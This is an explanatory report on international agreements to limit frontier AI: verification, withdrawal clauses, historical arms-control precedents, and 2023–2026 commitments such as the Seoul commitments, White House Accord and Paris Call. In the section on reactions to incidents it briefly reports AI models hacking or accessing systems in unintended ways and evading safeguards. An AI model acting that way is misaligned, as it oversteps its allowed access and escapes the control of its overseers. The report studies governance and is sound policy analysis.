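Most accusations would probably be false. If one of 1,000 large data centers were breaking the rules, a monitoring method that always detected the guilty one but also flagged 1 percent of the others would raise about ten false alarms along with the real one. Only about 9 percent of alarms would be correct. Baker and colleagues recommend gradually stronger steps: asking for an explanation, investigating, demanding closer inspection, temporarily pausing the suspected site and imposing partial penalties. Refusing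 to cooperate would itself break the agreement, whether or not the state was hiding anything.

Someone also has to decide whether a violation has occurred. Nuclear safeguards rely on the UN Security Council for this, but an AI agreement between the United States and China could not, because both countries can veto the council's decisions.

### Leaving and ending an agreement

States rarely accept permanent limits on their security policy. START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces, let either side withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, regards START as perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on computing power.

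Six months' notice of withdrawal was short compared with the years it takes to develop and build new missiles. In AI, six months would cover most of a typical lead, since Finke cites an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models. The notice gives other parties a useful warning only if limits and inspections remain in force until the last day. Otherwise, a state could announce its withdrawal and start training at once.

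Finke recommends requiring four months' notice before a member leaves, mainly because of countries outside the agreement. If one of them obtained enough chips to catch up, members would need to be free to respond before it finished its data center, and builders have completed a frontier data center in about four months. A longer notice period would give members more warning of each other's departure but less freedom to deal with an outsider.

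Withdrawal clauses don't keep a determined state in a treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 without formally withdrawing. A state is more likely to stay if it would lose something valuable by leaving, such as access to chips.

An agreement can also end because it has succeeded. None of the treaties Finke surveys sets out conditions for this, but an AI limit needs them because it would hold back benefits as well as dangers. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and it lets companies prepare to race as soon as it arrives. Expert agreement that alignment methods work would be a better measure of the danger, but governments could argue for years about whether experts had reached it.

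Finke's compromise is a five-year limit, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising it. If members can't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. The compromise is vulnerable to deadlock. If failure to agree ended the limit, a state that expected to win a new race would have a reason to reject every proposal. Keeping the limit in force would remove that reason but make states more reluctant to sign.

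### Four precedents

In June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

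The lesson of the Baruch Plan is that rivals need to make their concessions at the same time. For example, American and Chinese companies might slow down in the same month that Chinese data centers admitted inspectors. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have one advantage over Baruch, because nobody has built superintelligence and neither side would have to give up a weapon that only it owned. But they would also face a difficulty he did not, because private companies own most of the technology and their investors expect them to keep improving it.

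Nuclear safeguards show why inspectors must look beyond what a state declares. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, and as Avellar and Grunewald recount, the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s. It now considers a wide range of information about each country. AI inspectors would have a harder task in one respect, because a state can copy a finished model within hours, whereas uranium cannot be duplicated and leaves physical traces that inspectors can collect. AI inspectors would therefore have to catch a prohibited training run while it is under way.

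The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a large secret program anyway, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States and Russia have continued to accuse each other of violations. Without inspections, an honest member has no agreed way to show that it is complying, so suspicion can persist even when nobody is cheating.

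Daley writes that biology is hard to inspect because the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Talks on adding inspections failed because of disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. Large AI training runs are easier to monitor than biology because they need thousands of specialized chips. Small AI experiments are much more like biology, and a research ban that relied on promises alone would probably fail too.

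Governments built the framework for protecting the ozone layer before they agreed on limits. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them mainly to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. No country has withdrawn from either. An AI agreement could likewise set up its inspectors and procedures first and revise its limits as evidence arrived. Finke warns that AI is developing too fast to go without limits in the meantime, so he would impose them from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. The ozone agreements were also easier to accept because chemical companies found substitutes for the substances they had to give up, whereas a government that believes superintelligence would bring military dominance will not easily find another way to get it.

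## What governments and companies have agreed so far

Governments have promised to study the dangers of AI and keep each other informed, but they have not agreed to limit anything. They were at roughly the same stage with the ozone layer in 1985, when they adopted the Vienna Convention. That convention was at least a treaty, while most of the promises about AI are voluntary.

How much a commitment can restrain an AI race depends on who made it, whether it is legally binding, whether it covers catastrophic risk, whether anyone checks compliance, and whether it limits how fast developers may advance. As of early December 2026, no international agreement limited the speed of development. The commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 came closest to doing so.

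### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, warned in a joint declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised little beyond cooperating on research and developing their own policies. The summit also started a scientific review, which grew into the *International AI Safety Report*.

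At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But under this if-then commitment, each company chose its own level, judged for itself whether a model had reached it, and could revise the level later.

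At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States, whose vice president spoke at the summit about AI's opportunities, did not sign. Britain did not sign either, saying that the statement was vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

A year later, India held the AI Impact Summit, and more than 80 countries endorsed its New Delhi Declaration. This time both the United States and China took part. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Bletchley declaration concentrated on safety and equitable access, while the New Delhi text stresses security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". This emphasis is close to the Trump administration's position.

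The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley, while catastrophic risk had become less prominent. The two changes are probably connected, since governments can easily sign a text that requires nothing awkward of them. Many of the newer participants also had good reason to shift the focus, because a country with no frontier developers has none to restrain and may care more about getting access to AI at all.

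The G20, a group of the largest economies, produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) when it met in North Carolina in September 2026. The compact opens with what AI could do for productivity, factories and small businesses. China, Russia and the United States all endorsed it, so rivals can agree on a text about AI when its subject is growth. At the same meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for reactive policy, urging governments to regulate actual harms and leave theoretical ones alone.

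### A treaty, a code of conduct and a scientific panel

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, but the treaty binds only parties that ratify it. They must make sure that public bodies use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can apply the same duties to private companies or address the risks from companies' use of AI by other means. They must also consider banning uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights.

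The convention exempts national security, national defense and most research on systems not yet in use. It would not cover a secret military project to build superintelligence, or much of what a company does before it releases a model. Members report to one another on how they have applied the convention, but it provides for no international inspectors.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima process under Japan's leadership in 2023. Its voluntary code of conduct asks developers to look for severe risks before and after release. These include models helping people make weapons and, with unusual foresight for 2023, models copying themselves or training other models. Since 2025, companies have been able to describe how they apply the code in a questionnaire from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying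 them. Customers can use them to compare companies, but a company deciding whether it is safe to slow down learns little from its rivals' answers.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the strictest rules that any group of countries has adopted. Developers anywhere in the world that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue and order a model off the market. Developers can still advance as fast as they like if they do the required safety work, and they can avoid most of the rules by staying out of the EU market.

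In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarize the evidence every year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all countries. Neither body deals with military AI or can issue orders. The panel could still matter in a stag hunt, where each side's choice depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. But its position is weak in the United States, where its findings would matter most, because the US voted in February 2026 against appointing its members.

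### Two agreements in Washington

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on September 25, 2026. The White House said afterwards that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. The two countries would also speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

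These accounts rely largely on US announcements. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), although Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, considers the channel less substantial than its name suggests. For now it is an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Yang also thinks the two governments followed the wrong precedent, the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. Only a handful of states own nuclear weapons, and they keep them in known places under a chain of command. AI models spread much more freely, so the next serious incident may involve a model that neither government runs. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which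 developers use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September.

The hotline is still worth having, because a quick call might prevent a mistaken retaliation if an AI agent from one country got into the other's power grid. But it would only cover incidents that have already happened, and rivals who want to pace their AI development need to know what the other side is training now.

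Four days after the summit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. Monitoring models during training is the most valuable part because it covers models the company has not released.

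The Accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On December 3, the companies accepted deadlines for some of this, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

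Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the existing deadlines is also odd, since companies may hire auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to apply. Each company seems free to write its own standards, so passing an audit may only mean that the company met a standard it found convenient. Even excellent audits would leave the laboratories just as eager to be first, as Gan found.

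### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

On September 21, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called for mandatory testing by companies before models are released, and for companies to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". By the next day, 21 countries supported the statement, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first list included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

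Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, which stayed open to new signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine of each. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed. Britain had refused to sign a declaration in Paris 21 months earlier.

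Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta were absent from the Paris Call. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Call and the White House Accord. Microsoft signed only the Call, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the Accord. No Chinese developer signed either one. A laboratory therefore has close rivals that have not made the same promises.

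Some of the Paris wording is strong. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". The signatories list loss of control among the risks, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also plan to publish evaluation results in a common format, which would make it harder for a company to choose the test that makes it look best.

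Other parts of the agreement are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents "would help". The agreement contains no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks teeth. The official versions also differ on one important word. Canada's lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text add "verification". None of the commitments explains how the parties would verify anything.

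Two weeks later, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk with "independent and credible oversight". He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to an AFP story in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor, whom UN members had not yet chosen, will have to hold countries to the deadline.

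The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly about money. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries. Participants proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also backed an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. These resemble the two halves of the nuclear bargain, but nobody had yet made either half conditional on the other.

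The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that commerce and rivalry were driving an uncontrolled AI race. He said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### The commitments compared

| Agreement | Who is bound | Legal duty? | Catastrophic risk? | Who checks? | Speed limit? |
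|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations (2023–2026) | Governments that signed | No | Prominent only at Bletchley | Nobody | No |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Developers that choose to follow it | No | Yes | Nobody; companies report on themselves | No |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | No | Yes | Mostly the companies | Only if a company finds its own risk limit exceeded |
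| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify | Yes | Not specifically | Members, through reports | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers selling in the EU | Yes | Yes | European Commission | No, but it can order a model off the market |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Nobody | No | The panel can study it | Nobody | No |
| US–China channel and dialogue (September 2026) | Two governments | None announced | Serious incidents | Nobody | No |
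| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six American companies | No | Yes | Auditors the companies hire | No |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | No | Yes, including loss of control | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | No |

The legally binding agreements do not apply to China, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted any limit on its own projects. Frontier AI companies have accepted outside checks, but only ones they can arrange themselves.

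### How slowly talks can go

Negotiations on autonomous weapons show how long a further step might take. Governments discussed them for 13 years at a UN arms conference in Geneva before agreeing, on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Three days after the decision, Guterres was still calling for negotiations on a legally binding agreement.

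The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and the countries that build the weapons have the most to lose from strict rules. UN talks on frontier AI would face both problems. An agreement that began with the United States and China would avoid the consensus problem, but the countries building the technology would still have the most to lose. During those 13 years, autonomous weapons went from a prospect to something both armies use in Ukraine, and a framework for frontier AI that took as long would arrive in 2039.

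### Reaction or preparation

The first promises, made when governments met at Bletchley and companies set thresholds in Seoul, were about future dangers. No AI system had caused anything like a catastrophe at the time. Interest in remote dangers then faded until a series of incidents revived it.

The agreements of autumn 2026 are partly reactions to those incidents. In the Accord, the companies promised that their models would not hack or access systems in unintended ways, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases of models doing so. Anthropic alone had reported four, according to Mascellino. The leaders who issued the September call also began by citing AI systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real systems, but they asked for an institution that would act when a capability appears, before it does any harm.

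The agreements do more to warn of a danger than to prepare a response. Incident reports and monitoring during training would help people notice a danger. Shared evaluation methods and the UN panel would help them understand it, and the line between Bessent and He could carry the news to senior leaders. Almost nothing in these agreements would help anyone act in time, because the parties have not decided what they would do. For example, neither government has promised to stop anything if OpenAI tells Washington that a model has begun to improve itself without human help and Washington tells Beijing.

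### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of modest agreements can point to promises that later became law. After Seoul, many developers published safety frameworks because they had promised to. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish one from January 2026, which was easier to demand once most of them already had. The Accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this. Voluntary agreements also build experience that a strict one would need. An auditor who has spent a year inside OpenAI knows which records to ask for, and two governments that have compared their definitions of an incident have less to settle when they negotiate a limit.

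Skeptics answer that a voluntary promise can be a reason not to pass a law, because a company with four layers of control can tell Congress that the problem is being handled. The Trump administration seems to see the Accord this way. Its new AI task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the task force is also meant to stop governments from regulating too much. Companies also tend to drop voluntary promises that become burdensome. Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, but in February 2026 it dropped its own promise to pause, and nobody outside the company had the authority to object.

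Whether a weak agreement is worth having depends on how much it achieves and how much it reduces the chance of a strong one. Suppose a strong agreement would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and has a 30 percent chance of happening, for an expected reduction of 3 points. A weak agreement lowers the risk by 1 point, or by 10 if a strong one later replaces it. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected reduction is 10*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. This exceeds 3 as long as *p* is above 22 percent, so the weak agreement is worthwhile even if it cuts the chance of a strong one by a quarter. If the weak agreement lowers the risk by only 0.1 points, *p* must stay above 29 percent, so reducing the chance of a strong agreement by even one percentage point would make the weak one not worth having.

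By this measure, some loss of pressure on governments is acceptable if an agreement has real auditors, but not if it is an empty declaration. The Accord has not ended public pressure so far. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes both the Accord and the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

The companies' internal standards are due on January 31, 2027, and the task force's report is due at about the same time, if its 120 days run from early October. There should then be better evidence of whether the Accord was a first step. It will have been one if the administration uses the standards as the draft of a law, but the skeptics will have been right about the Accord if the administration cites them as proof that no law is needed.
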